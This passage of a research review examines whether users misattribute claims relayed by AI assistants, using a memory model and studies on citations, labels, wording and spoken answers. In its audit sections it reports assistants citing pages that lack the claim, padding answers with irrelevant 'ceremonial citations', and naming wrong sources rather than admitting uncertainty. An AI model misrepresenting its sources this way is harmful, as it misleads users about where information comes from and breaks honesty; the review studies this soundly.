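In the table, direct evidence would mean a study in which an assistant relayed claims from named outside sources and users later said who had made them. None of the predictions has such evidence. "By analogy" means the evidence comes from other media, other tasks or measures of belief.

| Condition | Crediting the assistant | Term affected | Evidence | What would refute the prediction |
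|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low involvement | More likely | Lower n | By analogy | Users with no stake in the topic credit the assistant no more often than users with one |
| Unfamiliar publisher | More likely | Lower n and r | By analogy | Users credit the assistant no more often for an unknown paper's claims than for their usual paper's |
| Several sources merged | More likely | Higher g, lower n and r for each source | Absent | Merging three sources produces no more credit for the assistant than relaying one |
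| Paraphrase instead of quotation | Slightly more likely | Higher g, but perhaps higher r | By analogy, conflicting | With the source named equally clearly, paraphrases produce no more credit for the assistant |
| Spoken instead of written answer | More likely | Lower n, higher g | By analogy | Listeners credit the assistant no more often than readers of the same words |
| Long delay | More likely, up to a limit | Lower r | By analogy | Users credit the assistant no more often after a week than straight after reading |
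| Content typical of an assistant | More likely | Higher g | By analogy | Users who have forgotten the source name the assistant no more often for typical content |
| User reworks the claim | Less likely | Lower g | By analogy | Users who rewrote the claim credit the assistant as often as users who only read it |

A finding of no difference would count against a prediction only if the study was large enough to detect a difference worth caring about.

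The prediction about involvement is based on Kang and colleagues' finding that less involved readers relied mainly on the portal when judging a story's credibility. The finding supports the prediction only indirectly, because it doesn't address who gets the credit.

The British browsing data are more relevant to familiarity. Kalogeropoulos and Newman found that among readers who arrived from a search engine, 61 per cent correctly named the BBC, but only 19 per cent correctly named the Independent or the Mirror. However, readers who forget the publisher may credit a better-known rival instead of the assistant. Mirny and Spiller mention reports that up to 40 per cent of people who praised Energizer's advertisements with the pink drumming bunny thought they were for Duracell. If readers credit a rival in this way, unfamiliarity would lower g as well as r, and the prediction could fail.

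Delay can raise the chance that the assistant is credited only up to a limit. In the worked example, the chance rises from 0.48 to 0.60, the value of g, if Tom completely forgets the Courier. After several months he may have forgotten the chat as well, which would lower g. Credit for the assistant could therefore rise for some weeks and then decline, so a study with only one delayed test might miss the rise.

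When people guess where a claim came from, they are influenced by what each source typically says. In an exploratory analysis of medical claims that laypeople had made, Mirny and Spiller found that participants were more likely to misattribute facts than opinions to medical experts. People who forget where they learned a fact may credit whoever seems likely to know it, which for many users could be the assistant. These guesses depend on what users think an assistant sounds like, and they may be wrong about that. Zindulka and colleagues cite studies in which people trying to identify AI-written text were right only 50 to 55 per cent of the time. People also don't always guess AI when in doubt, as Metzger and colleagues found no such preference with trivia.

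Reworking is the one condition that should reduce credit for the assistant, because people come to think of the idea as their own.

### Merging several sources

When an assistant merges sources, it may state the claim, name the authority behind it and describe the evidence, all in the same voice. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) argues that this makes it harder to tell a source from its summary. A user might reasonably conclude that the assistant worked out the answer itself.

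Yet three names also give the user three chances to remember one. If q is the chance of remembering any particular source, and the three memories are independent, the chance of remembering at least one is

1 − (1 − q)³

For the Courier alone, nr was 0.2. If each of three sources were as memorable as that, the chance of remembering at least one would be 0.49, and with g = 0.6, the chance of crediting the assistant would fall from 0.48 to 0.31. For merging to increase credit for the assistant with g unchanged, q, the chance of remembering each source, would have to drop below about 0.07. That could happen if the names appear together in a list that readers skip. Researchers would also have to decide whether naming one of three sources counts as a correct answer.

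Whether the sources disagree may also matter. *The effect of disagreement on children's source memory performance* reports that, in two experiments taken together, young children were better at saying how they knew something when there had been disagreement about it. If adults are similar, users would remember two health sites better when an assistant reports a dispute between them than when it blends them into a single recommendation.

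### Spoken answers

A listener can't notice a source that the assistant doesn't mention. *Alexa, what is going on with the impeachment?* tested news answers from Amazon's voice assistant and found problems with their provenance. Gaiser and Utz report in *Is Hearing Really Believing?* that most of the answers in that research were of unknown origin, which makes n zero for those answers.

Gaiser and Utz also tested whether the source of information affects how credible listeners find it. In two experiments with about 400 people each, participants received six search results, either as text or in a smart speaker's voice. Each result named a credible source, a less credible one or none. The table shows how credible participants found the information, on a scale from 1 to 7.

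| Source named | Text, first experiment | Speech, first experiment | Text, second experiment | Speech, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credible source | 5.65 | 5.80 | 5.60 | 5.81 |
| No source | 5.37 | 5.79 | 5.58 | 5.91 |

Spoken answers were more credible overall than written ones in both experiments, and leaving out the source did not reduce their credibility. Leaving it out made written answers less credible in the first experiment but had almost no effect on them in the second. The evidence that a missing source matters less to listeners than to readers is therefore weak.

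These ratings can't show whom listeners would name as the origin. The first experiment included a question about recall, but Gaiser and Utz left the results out of the paper. IWM's *Hearing is Believing?* (2026) describes Gaiser's doctoral thesis on smart speakers, which is also about credibility. The Stanford Graduate School of Business describes studies of persuasion, in which spoken recommendations for products such as beer and blenders influenced choices more than written ones.

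Laboratory research gives little reason to think that people forget the source of information more readily when they hear it than when they see it written. In *Differential effects of ongoing EEG beta and theta power on memory formation*, a small study, participants recalled the source of 18.3 per cent of written words and 17.4 per cent of spoken ones. *Short-Term Source Amnesia Does Not Persist in Auditory Modality* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2019) found that people often couldn't identify the source of something they had just seen if they didn't expect the question, but this failure did not occur with material they had heard. *Monitoring what is real* found that hearing word pairs instead of reading them made people worse at identifying the source of what they had imagined, but not of what they had perceived.

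So if speech does increase credit for the assistant, it more likely does so through n and g. Utz points out that people can reread a written text, and that they tend to accept what they hear in conversation without asking for sources. Tom can't reread a spoken name he missed while the kettle was boiling. Some listeners do want a source, though. Users in *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (2020) asked for one in their comments.

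A voice may also make the assistant seem more like someone with its own knowledge. *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), an online experiment with 2,165 Americans, found that people attributed more human characteristics to a simulated language model when it used speech as well as text. Nobody has shown that this makes people more likely to credit the assistant with a claim.

### Quotation and paraphrase

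Assistants often paraphrase the news. The Reuters Institute found that, across 45 markets, 34 per cent of people who used chatbots for news used them for summaries. In the experiments closest to this situation, people remembered the source less well when it was quoted than when it was paraphrased.

In *The Influence of Direct and Indirect Speech on Source Memory*, Eerland and Zwaan wrote two versions of a story about four colleagues in a pub. One version put everything the colleagues said in quotation marks, and the other reported it indirectly, as in "John said that he liked the food". Readers then answered 24 questions about who had said what.

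In the first two experiments, readers of indirect speech were only slightly better than readers of direct speech at naming the right character, and the difference in each could have been due to chance. But they were reliably better at remembering whether a man or a woman had spoken. In the third experiment, the story opened with a description of each character, and readers named the right one 62 per cent of the time with indirect speech and 52 per cent with direct speech. In the fourth, the figures were 53 and 46 per cent. Memory for what the characters had said was 85 per cent in both versions, so indirect speech improved source memory but not item memory.

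Eerland and Zwaan attribute this to a shift in perspective. "He said that I was a liar" keeps the narrator's perspective, whereas "He said, 'You are a liar'" changes the tense and pronoun and moves the reader into the scene. They argue that this shift weakens the link between the speaker's name and the words. A quotation may help readers remember the exact words but not who said them.

In the third experiment there were four characters to choose from, so guessing alone would be right 25 per cent of the time. Corrected for guessing, the results correspond to memory for the speaker of about 0.49 for indirect speech and 0.36 for direct speech. If r had those values for an assistant's paraphrase and quotation, with n = 0.5 and g = 0.6, the chance of crediting the assistant would be 0.45 for the paraphrase and 0.49 for the quotation. But if paraphrasing also raised g from 0.6 to just over 0.65,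 the two chances would be equal.

A rise of that size is plausible because a paraphrase sounds like the assistant, and wording swayed the participants in Zindulka and colleagues' study. But those participants could see the sentences, whereas Tom would have only his memory. Eerland and Zwaan's readers could choose only among the four characters. The narrator, the nearest equivalent of the assistant, was not an option, so the experiments provide no evidence about g.

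This is why the table lists only a slight predicted increase for paraphrase, which is the least secure of the eight predictions. The prediction also assumes that the assistant names the Courier whether it paraphrases or quotes. In practice, a paraphrase can easily omit the name, while a quotation usually includes it, and that difference in n could have a larger effect than anything Eerland and Zwaan measured.

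Research on how assistants should present sources has focused on how users check answers. Participants in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) liked excerpts from the source because they made answers easier to verify. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024) compared systems that ranged from quoting sources to writing freely, and found that people rated freer answers as more useful but took longer to check them. Neither study measured whether users remembered the source.

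### Two contrasting cases

Two examples show how the conditions combine, one involving Tom's kitchen speaker and the other his daily newspaper. In the first, Tom is cooking when he asks the speaker how to sleep during the day after a night shift. The assistant merges advice from the websites of a hospital, a sleep charity and a pharmacy chain. It names all three in its opening sentence, then talks for half a minute about dark curtains and a cool bedroom.

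He has no screen to look at, and *Understanding voice-based information uncertainty* (2023) notes that voice interfaces lack the visual cues people use to judge health information. He also expects an assistant to know this kind of advice. All this suggests that n and r are low and g is high.

In the second case, Tom reads the Courier every day. He asks the assistant about rest rooms in hospitals, and it replies with a sentence quoted from the Courier, with the paper's name in front. He is likely to notice the name, since AI users in one study said they scanned citations for outlets they trusted, often without clicking on them, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. He is also likely to remember it. Kalogeropoulos and Newman found that 78 per cent of the Guardian's regular readers named it correctly even when they came from a search engine, though that figure comes from only 46 surveys.

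The values below are invented, with n and r in the first case referring to at least one of the three sites.

| Case | n | r | g | Chance of crediting the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken health answer, three sites | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.66 |
| Written quotation, usual newspaper | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.11 |

Memory and guessing contribute about equally to this gap. If the health answer kept its g but had the newspaper's n and r, the chance of the assistant being credited would fall from 0.66 to 0.26. If it kept its n and r but had the newspaper's g, the chance would fall to 0.28. The newspaper's g is low because if Tom forgets where the figure came from, he may guess his usual paper out of habit.

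The prediction for the newspaper depends much more on its familiarity than on the quotation marks, which might even make its name slightly harder to remember. The prediction would be wrong if users credited the assistant as often in the second case as in the first. If they credited it less often, the reason would still be unclear, because the cases differ in whether the answer is spoken, the number of sources, wording, topic and familiarity. Researchers would have to change one feature at a time, for example by having the speaker read out the Courier's sentence, or by putting the three health sites' advice on a screen.

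## What citations and links do

The answer Tom read about naps ended with a link to the Courier. That link can keep him from naming the wrong source a week later only if it opens the page that the claim about lane drifting came from. Tom also has to see the link and connect it with that claim rather than with the advice about coffee. He has to understand and remember that the Courier reported the finding and the assistant only repeated it.

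Each step depends on the ones before it, so modest losses compound. If every step succeeded four times in five, about a third of users (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33) would end up with the right source. In the formula (1 − nr)g, the first four steps determine n and the fifth determines r.

A wrong citation can do more harm than one nobody sees, because a user who notices it, connects it with the claim and remembers it will name the wrong source. The more reliably users complete these steps, the more often this will happen.

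### How often citations are wrong

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is a joint audit by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union. In late May and early June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of four assistants, and their journalists rated 2,709 answers. They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers. Significant sourcing problems were the most common, appearing in 31 per cent of all answers.

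| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Gemini accounted for more than half of the serious sourcing problems. For the other three assistants together, the rate was about 18 per cent.

Gemini often named a broadcaster without linking to it. In 54 per cent of its answers, the journalists found a statement about sources that was wrong or that they couldn't verify, compared with at most 4 per cent for any other assistant. The questions may have encouraged this, because each began with a request such as "Use NPR sources where possible". BBC/EBU suggest that Gemini may have complied only in its wording. Most users don't begin their questions that way, so the problem may be less common in ordinary use.

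The sourcing figure also combines errors that would mislead users in different ways. Gemini gave no direct link in 42 per cent of its answers, which makes it easier for users to credit the assistant with the information. Other errors would make users credit an outlet with something it never said. Perplexity told the German broadcaster ARD that its news programme Tagesschau had described Viktor Orbán's rule as authoritarian and illiberal, but the cited page didn't contain this. Perplexity also found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's website about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, and concluded that he hadn't, according to the broadcaster.

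One Gemini answer described the risk from bird flu as the expert consensus "from the BBC News and other health authorities". A reader who believed this would mistake BBC News, which reports expert opinion, for a source of that opinion.

For *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in Columbia Journalism Review, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked them to identify details including the headline and original publisher. According to TechSpot, they used 200 articles from 20 publishers and made sure that a Google search for each excerpt would return the article in the top three results. Fortune (2025) reported that the tools answered incorrectly more than 60 per cent of the time and rarely admitted uncertainty. They mostly named a wrong source instead of saying they didn't know.

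The AI search tools in the Tow Center's test had to trace a passage back to its source. In ordinary use, a search tool finds pages first and then writes an answer from them. The test's 60 per cent figure therefore can't be compared with the broadcasters' 31 per cent, or treated as the share of everyday citations that are wrong. Government Technology's *How often do AI search engines cite incorrect sources?* goes too far in answering "Sixty percent of the time".

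Both tests covered 2025 products, and assistants were already improving then. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51 per cent in research published that February to 37 per cent in the later audit. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (August 2026) reported that popular chatbots mostly pushed back against false stories spread by foreign states. But a chatbot can answer correctly without citing the original source, as several did when Suzgun and colleagues asked about BBC stories. According to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, the EBU's members want to continue their audit on a rolling basis, which would give a more current rate.

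A page can contain a claim without being its original source. A BBC/EBU toolkit for developers lists incorrect attribution of secondary or syndicated content as a separate kind of error. An auditor would probably accept the link to the Courier for the sentence about lane drifting, even though the finding was Hellström's.

### How many people look

According to the Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026), 10 per cent of people across 48 markets use AI chatbots for news each week, up from 7 per cent a year earlier. Of these users, 42 per cent say they always or often click through to the original news source, ranging from 26 per cent in Denmark to 56 per cent in South Korea. The figure is 44 per cent among people who get news from search engines and 36 per cent among those who get it from social media.

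A much lower figure, 4 per cent, has also circulated, but it is a share of everyone surveyed in 27 markets, including people who don't use chatbots for news. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) says that 9 per cent of people in those markets use chatbots for news, and 42 per cent of 9 per cent is just under 4 per cent. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* presents the figure as a share of users, saying that 44 per cent of active users trust AI-generated news but "only 4 percent regularly click through".

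The 42 per cent figure is based on people's descriptions of their own habits, not a count of the links they opened, and someone who clicks "often" may still ignore most links. These users also follow the news unusually closely. The Reuters Institute classes 38 per cent of them as "news lovers", compared with 22 per cent of all respondents.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) observed how 303 paid participants used a website that answered questions with ChatGPT. In March 2024, each participant asked ten questions of their own. Some saw no citations, while others saw either one or five after each answer, shown as numbers in brackets. Moving the mouse over a number displayed a web address.

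Participants checked citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or 9.8 per cent. Yet 83 of the 197 people who saw citations, or 42 per cent, checked at least one. This matches the Reuters Institute's figure only by coincidence, but it shows how a large share of people can check citations while most citations go unchecked. Having more citations seemed to encourage checking, since 58 per cent of participants who saw five per answer checked at least once, compared with 25 per cent of those who saw one.

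Hovering over a number takes less effort than opening a page, so even fewer participants might have read the sources. But they had no particular stake in the answers, so they had less reason to check than Tom did.

A person can also learn the source without clicking if the link shows the publisher's name. In Ding's experiment, participants saw only a number, so for nine answers in ten they never found out whose website was cited.

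Clicking a link also does not ensure that people remember the publisher, as the British browsing data showed. Many people click for reasons unrelated to attribution. Among chatbot users who click through to news, 51 per cent told the Reuters Institute that they wanted more detail. Chatbot users who clicked through were more likely than users of search engines or social media to say they wanted to verify the story or learn about its source. Some of their clicks may therefore help with attribution, but a click rate on its own mainly measures traffic.

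### Trusting citations without checking them

Citations make people trust answers more. Ding and colleagues asked participants to rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The average was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was small enough to be due to chance.

Of the 197 participants who saw citations, 87 saw random addresses taken from the citations for earlier participants' questions. Ding and colleagues report that even random citations increased trust, but their regression provides weaker support for this. Relevant citations added an estimated 0.39 points, and random ones added 0.27 points less. Random citations therefore added only about 0.13 points, which could be due to chance, judging by the published standard errors.

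However, the gap between relevant and random citations is hard to explain. The two looked identical until a participant moved the mouse over a citation number, which happened for only about one answer in ten. To lower the average by 0.27 points, the ratings of those answers would have had to fall by nearly three points. But answers whose random citations participants had checked averaged 7.55, only about 0.6 below the average for all answers with citations. Participants who discovered a random citation didn't reliably lower their ratings of later answers either.

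Most of the gap probably arose because the people who happened to receive random citations were already slightly less trusting. If so, it is fairer to combine the two citation groups and compare them with people who saw no citations. In that comparison, a bracketed number raised ratings by about 0.4 points, whatever it pointed to. But the analysis treats each person's ten ratings as independent, so even this result is less certain than the published statistics suggest.

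Participants who checked a citation tended to trust the answer less. When they checked random citations, they trusted the answer no more than one with no citations. But the researchers didn't assign anyone to check, so this doesn't show that checking reduces trust. People may have checked because they already had doubts, as the researchers had predicted.

Even the relevant citations were added after ChatGPT had written the answers. The researchers searched Google for pages relevant to each answer and attached the top results. These pages could corroborate an answer but had not contributed to it, so a participant who remembered one of them as the answer's origin would have been wrong.

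A larger experiment provides better evidence that people trust invalid citations. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 American adults search results for nine set questions. Among those who saw AI-generated answers, reference links increased both trust and willingness to share the answer with a friend. Invalid links, including broken and invented ones, did so as much as valid ones did.

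Links reliably increased trust in answers about inflation policy, police oversight and whether AI will replace jobs, but not in answers about vaccines or healthcare. Tom's question was about health and safety, so a link might increase his trust less than the overall result suggests.

Li and Aral also found that people who trusted AI answers more clicked more, whereas in Ding's experiment the people who checked citations were less trusting. Both results can be right, because hovering over a citation number to see where it leads is a way of checking, while someone who clicks a link may just want to read more.

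The same indifference to whether citations are any good appears when people choose between answers. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, ran a website where users asked a question, received answers from two unnamed AI search systems and could vote for the better one. For about 800 conversations, a language model judged whether each cited page supported the claim beside it, contradicted it or was irrelevant. The researchers then estimated how citations were related to votes, using a model in which the chance that a user prefers answer A to answer B is

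P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

Here d is the sum of the measured differences between the two answers, each multiplied by a coefficient. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. If two answers were otherwise equal, one that was a standard deviation ahead in either kind of citation would win about 57 per cent of the time. Answers with more citations may also have been better in ways the researchers didn't measure, so the votes aren't proof that irrelevant citations persuaded anyone.

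*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) analysed 1,534 votes from the same website, each between two answers that cited news. Neither the quality nor the political leaning of the cited outlets was reliably related to users' choices. Yang suggests that users may not look closely at which sources an answer cites. Another possible reason is that users had few low-quality outlets to reject, because around 90 per cent or more of the rated news citations from each company's models were to high-quality outlets.

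Interviews help explain why people trust citations they haven't read. The Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI) interviewed 53 people in India and the United States in October 2025 for *Chatbots for News* (2026). They all used chatbots at least weekly, and they shared their screens to show how. CNTI's *Where Information Comes From* reports that most of them took the presence of sources as proof that an answer was accurate. One American saw no need to check because "you can always double check if you want to".

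The interviewees typically opened the list of sources or hovered over the links, then judged the answer by the sites they saw. They made more effort when an answer contradicted what they believed or when a mistake would have serious consequences. Even then, they most often asked a second chatbot, which could confirm a fact without showing where it came from. There were exceptions, including a person in CNTI's *Case Studies* who opened the linked articles and compared them with the chatbot's summary. Columbia Journalism Review reports that people in a related study still relied on authoritative outlets for important stories.

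These findings all concern trust, preference or checking, and none shows that a citation helped someone name the right source. In Ding's experiment, trust increased even though most participants never learned what the source was.

### Connecting a link with a claim

None of these studies asked users which sentence they thought a citation supported. In the broadcasters' audit, when asked how long Vladimir Putin had been president, Perplexity also named five of his children without giving a source. Because the answer later cited the Canadian broadcaster CBC, CBC's reviewer worried that readers would think the names came from there too. Readers could make a similar mistake about the coffee advice in Tom's answer, which came just before the link to the Courier.

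A long list of sources makes it even harder to connect a claim to its source. When asked about renaming the Gulf of Mexico, Perplexity listed nine pages from the Belgian broadcaster VRT but used only three. The others included articles about first-class train seats and a mumps outbreak. The Finnish broadcaster Yle called such references "ceremonial citations" because they suggest thorough research without supporting the answer.

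Users also have to understand what a citation means. CNTI found that interviewees often assumed chatbots had "read" and "understood" the pages they linked to, so the answers must reflect those pages accurately. One person in India called chatbots "nothing but a library" of information stored by humans.

People who think this way don't expect the assistant to add anything of its own, so they are unlikely to credit it with Hellström's finding, even if they forget where it came from. In the formula, their g would be low. But for the same reason, they are more likely to credit the Courier with the coffee advice, and to blame the Courier if the advice is bad.

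Citations could therefore replace one kind of misattribution with another. Users may credit the assistant less often for claims it relays, but credit the cited outlet more often for claims the assistant added. Whether they make fewer mistakes overall would depend on how much the assistant adds and how precisely it places its links.

### Whether anyone remembers the citation

No published experiment appears to have tested whether citations reduce source misattribution by varying the citations in an assistant's answers and later asking users who had made the claims. Zindulka and colleagues' memory test involved no cited sources.

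Psychological research on source memory gives some reason to expect that the form of a citation matters. A number in brackets looks the same for every source, so it gives Tom nothing to remember the Courier by. A link that shows the newspaper's name lets him connect that name with the claim, though he could still forget the name.

Researchers could test how citations and links affect attribution by giving people the same answer in four versions: with no citation, with a number in brackets, with a link that shows the right publisher's name, and with a link that shows the wrong one. Each answer would contain a claim from a source and a detail added by the assistant. Some participants would try to identify who made each claim right after reading, and others would do so a week later.

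An experiment testing whether people remember the sources of claims would have to cite each publisher equally often. In the data Yang analysed, 22.8 per cent of the news citations from OpenAI's models went to Reuters. If the experiment used the same proportions, someone who had forgotten every source and always guessed Reuters would be right more than a fifth of the time.

A named link would reduce misattribution if fewer people credited the assistant with the relayed claim, without more people crediting the publisher with the assistant's addition. If the second error rose as much as the first fell, the link would only have replaced one error with the other. The version with the wrong name would show how much harm an incorrect citation does. If people who saw it named the wrong publisher no more often than people who saw no citation, they probably hadn't noticed or remembered the name, and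 correct links would be unlikely to help them either.

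## What labels, wording, reminders and records do

Besides linking to the Courier, the assistant has other ways to tell Tom that his answer about naps drew on it. It could label the answer, name the newspaper in the sentence, give each source its own look, or prompt him to think about sources. It could also keep a record for him to consult, so he wouldn't need to remember the source at all. Most experiments on these measures test trust or belief, but in a few, participants have to say where a claim came from.

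### Labels that name the assistant

Disclaimers on AI products are often about the assistant rather than its sources. In January 2026, ChatGPT's disclaimer was "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Consider checking important information." This might prompt Tom to check the nap claim, but it can't help him identify the Courier as its source.

Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *AI talking science*, tested a disclaimer about a chatbot's unknown data sources and possible problems with quality. In October 2023, they asked 508 adults in Germany to imagine that a friend wanted advice about sunscreen with nanoparticles. Everyone read a chat on the subject with a chatbot called ChatAI, and some participants, chosen at random, also saw the disclaimer.

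The disclaimer had no reliable effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its information. It accounted for about 0.5 per cent of the variation in trustworthiness that other factors left unexplained, compared with about 23 per cent for people's general attitude to chatbots. The disclaimer made ChatAI seem slightly less objective, but by less than the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance to count.

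Many participants may not have taken in the disclaimer, since 55 per cent failed a check on whether they recalled being told about ChatAI's data sources. Excluding them left the results much the same, although the smaller sample also made any effect harder to detect. Greussing and colleagues suggest that the disclaimer may instead have been too general, or that the advice may have fitted what participants already believed. The experiment didn't test whether anyone could name the source of a claim.

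König and colleagues' test of a ChatGPT note provides better evidence. About a third of the people who saw the note could name ChatGPT or AI as the writer, whereas none of the 391 who didn't see it did, so some readers learned this from the note. Trust was only slightly lower with the note, averaging 5.21 out of 7 compared with 5.38 without it, and the difference could be due to chance.

People who noticed the note were less willing to share the information than people who overlooked it (3.34 versus 3.83 on a 7-point scale). However, the researchers didn't choose who noticed it, and those who did were better educated and knew more about nutrition, so the note may not explain the difference.

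For a relayed claim, a label like "Written by ChatGPT" could increase misattribution, because it makes the assistant easier to remember without naming the Courier. If the label raised g (the chance that a user who doesn't remember the Courier names the assistant) from 0.6 to 0.7, the chance of crediting the assistant in the earlier example would rise from 0.48 to 0.56. A label that separated the two roles, such as "Reported by the Courier, reworded by ChatGPT", would avoid this problem if people read it.

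Labels can also affect where people think unlabelled claims came from. In the second experiment in *Source memory for advertisements*, students later misattributed unlabelled claims to advertising more often than they did claims labelled with the testing institute's name. If an assistant labelled every claim it relayed, Tom might correctly infer that the unlabelled coffee advice was the assistant's own. But if it labelled only some of the claims it relayed, he might wrongly attribute the others to the assistant.

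Labels also did not stop students from guessing a claim's source by how plausible it was. Whatever the label had said, they attributed implausible claims to advertising more often than plausible ones. Tom might likewise forget a clear label and then decide that the coffee advice sounded too odd to have come from a newspaper.

### Warnings two weeks later

A warning about a particular claim can have a large effect at first. In *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, 418 Americans completed two sessions two weeks apart and rated the accuracy of 15 headlines from 1 to 5. The researchers had invented three of the headlines and warned everyone that these were false. One group had to click through a warning before seeing each false headline, another saw the warning in a box underneath it, and the third saw the warning only after rating it.

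The third group first rated the headlines before any warning, so those ratings measure how believable the headlines were without one. People warned beforehand rated false headlines that suited their own party 1.28 points lower than the third group first did, and false headlines that suited the other party 0.73 points lower.

Two weeks later, participants saw the headlines again without warnings. The group warned beforehand no longer gave reliably lower ratings than the group warned afterwards, but its ratings were still 0.29 points lower than those of the group that had seen the box. When participants finally sorted all the headlines as true or false, they marked an average of 1.36 of the three invented ones as true.

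The similar ratings show that a warning placed first, which had looked very effective at the start, gave little lasting advantage over the alternatives. The warnings may still have had some effect. Every group had received one by then, and a group that never saw one might have believed the headlines even more.

The researchers also asked whether people had come across the stories outside the survey. A fifth of participants remembered seeing at least one of the three, although the researchers had invented them and checked that no similar news existed. Most of these answers were probably source misattributions, and they were about as common whichever kind of warning people had received. Belief also rose more over the two weeks among people who made this mistake. This may be because they thought they had read the story somewhere that carried no warning, but people who found a story convincing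 might also have assumed that they had seen it in the news.

In the nap pod example, this suggests that the assistant should repeat its caveat about the manufacturer whenever the claim comes up, but it can do that only in its own chats. If a colleague repeats the figure to Tom in the porters' room, Tom has to supply the caveat himself.

### Putting the source in the sentence

The phrase "The Courier reports that" names a source and shows readers that the speaker is passing something on. Mahr and Csibra (2021), in *The effect of source claims on statement believability and speaker accountability*, tested how such wording affects belief and memory. Participants read short stories in which two people contradicted each other about a past event. Some speakers said "I saw that…", some said "Somebody told me that…", and some just stated what had happened.

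In the second experiment, 183 people rated how much they believed each statement, solved 50 simple sums, and then took an unannounced memory test. They tried to recall whether each speaker had claimed to see the event, claimed to have been told about it, or given no source. The last column below is a rough estimate, calculated by multiplying the share of wrong answers by the average proportion of errors that were "saw it".

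| What the speaker said | Remembered correctly | Wrongly remembered as "I saw" |
|---|---|---|
| "I saw that…" | 68% | – |
| "Somebody told me that…" | 64% | about 17% |
| No source | 56% | about 38% |

The difference between 64 and 56 per cent could be due to chance, but people made different kinds of error. When they misremembered a statement that gave no source, they nearly always recalled the speaker claiming to have seen the event. When they misremembered "somebody told me", they recalled "I saw" about as often as no source. Marking statements as second-hand therefore seems to have roughly halved how often people later remembered them as first-hand.

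This is the most encouraging result for wording, though it may not carry over fully to assistants. The speakers in the stories could plausibly have witnessed what they described, so readers could reasonably assume they had. Tom knows that an assistant did not watch nurses in a driving simulator, so if it gives the 30 per cent figure without a source, he may instead take it for something the assistant knows or has worked out. The experiment also tested memory within minutes, and "somebody" gave participants no name to remember. At most, it suggests that Tom would remember that the claim came from someone else.

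Such wording can make a claim less believable. In the first experiment, participants believed a statement introduced with "somebody told me" 1.73 points less than one without a source, whereas "I saw" raised belief by only 0.25 points, which could be due to chance. They also held the speaker less responsible if a second-hand statement turned out to be false. A named source could have the opposite effect on belief. Mahr and Csibra point out that a doctor may know more than you do about the cause of your symptoms. The BBC's name also made WhatsApp messages more believable.

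A vague attribution may be the worst choice for memory. Mahr and Csibra describe an experiment in which people passing on rumours tended to credit "a friend of a friend", which kept the rumour believable while limiting their own responsibility. The phrase "studies show that" could do the same for an assistant, making a claim sound well sourced without giving Tom anyone to credit.

Some languages require speakers to mark how they know things. A Turkish speaker who saw her father come home says *Babam eve geldi*. If she only heard about it, or inferred it from the car in the garage, she says *Babam eve gelmiş*. If constant marking trains people to keep track of sources, Turkish speakers should be good at it.

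In *Does evidentiality support source monitoring and false belief understanding?* (2023), Kandemirci, Theakston and colleagues studied 100 children aged three and four in Turkey and the UK. Turkish-speaking children who were better at using the direct form were also better at source monitoring. This is a correlation, and children who already keep track of sources may find the grammar easier to learn. An earlier comparison that Kandemirci and colleagues cite found that children who spoke Korean, which also has compulsory evidential markers, were no better at source monitoring than English-speaking children. There is little reason to expect that regularly reading "reports that" will make users better at remembering sources in general. The *-miş* ending also doesn't name the source, so it could help a listener remember only that a claim was indirect.

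### Name first or last, quotation or paraphrase

The answer Tom received named the Courier before the claim about lane drifting. Whether the source comes before or after the claim within a sentence may not matter. In their first experiment with the story about four colleagues in a pub, Eerland and Zwaan put the speaker's name before every quotation for some readers and after it for others. Each group matched 54 per cent of the remarks to the right character.

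When a source appears only at the end of an answer, readers have to remember several claims until they reach it and then work out which ones it covers. The pub story never separated names from remarks like this, so its results don't show how much the separation matters. A direct test would give people the same three-sentence answer, with either "the Courier reports that" in the relevant sentence or "Source: the Courier" at the end, and ask them a week later who made each claim. The answer should include a claim that the assistant added, because a name at the end might lead people to credit the Courier with everything above it.

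Whether Tom should quote or paraphrase depends on what he needs to remember. Eerland, Engelen and Zwaan (2013) found that direct speech strengthens memory for a sentence's exact wording, whereas the pub story experiments found that indirect speech helped readers remember who had spoken. A quotation should serve him better if he wants to repeat the Courier's words accurately in the hospital newsletter. If he only needs to know whose finding it was, a paraphrase such as "The Courier reports that nurses drifted less" may be better.

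Indirect speech also doesn't seem to make a text duller. Eerland and Zwaan measured how absorbed readers were in the story, on a scale from 15 to 105. In the second experiment, readers of indirect speech scored 60.5 and readers of direct speech 55.1. The first and third experiments found no reliable difference. A story about a trip to the pub is very different from a two-sentence answer about naps, but these results give no reason to think attributing a paraphrase would put readers off.

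Developers could require such wording in the rules they publish for their models. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the core of the company's rules as a "chain of command" for deciding which instructions apply when OpenAI, developers and users want different things. The chain of command determines whose instructions a model follows, not whose claims it is relaying. A rule about attribution could make assistants name sources more consistently, but researchers would still need to test whether users then remembered those sources.

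### Making sources look or sound different

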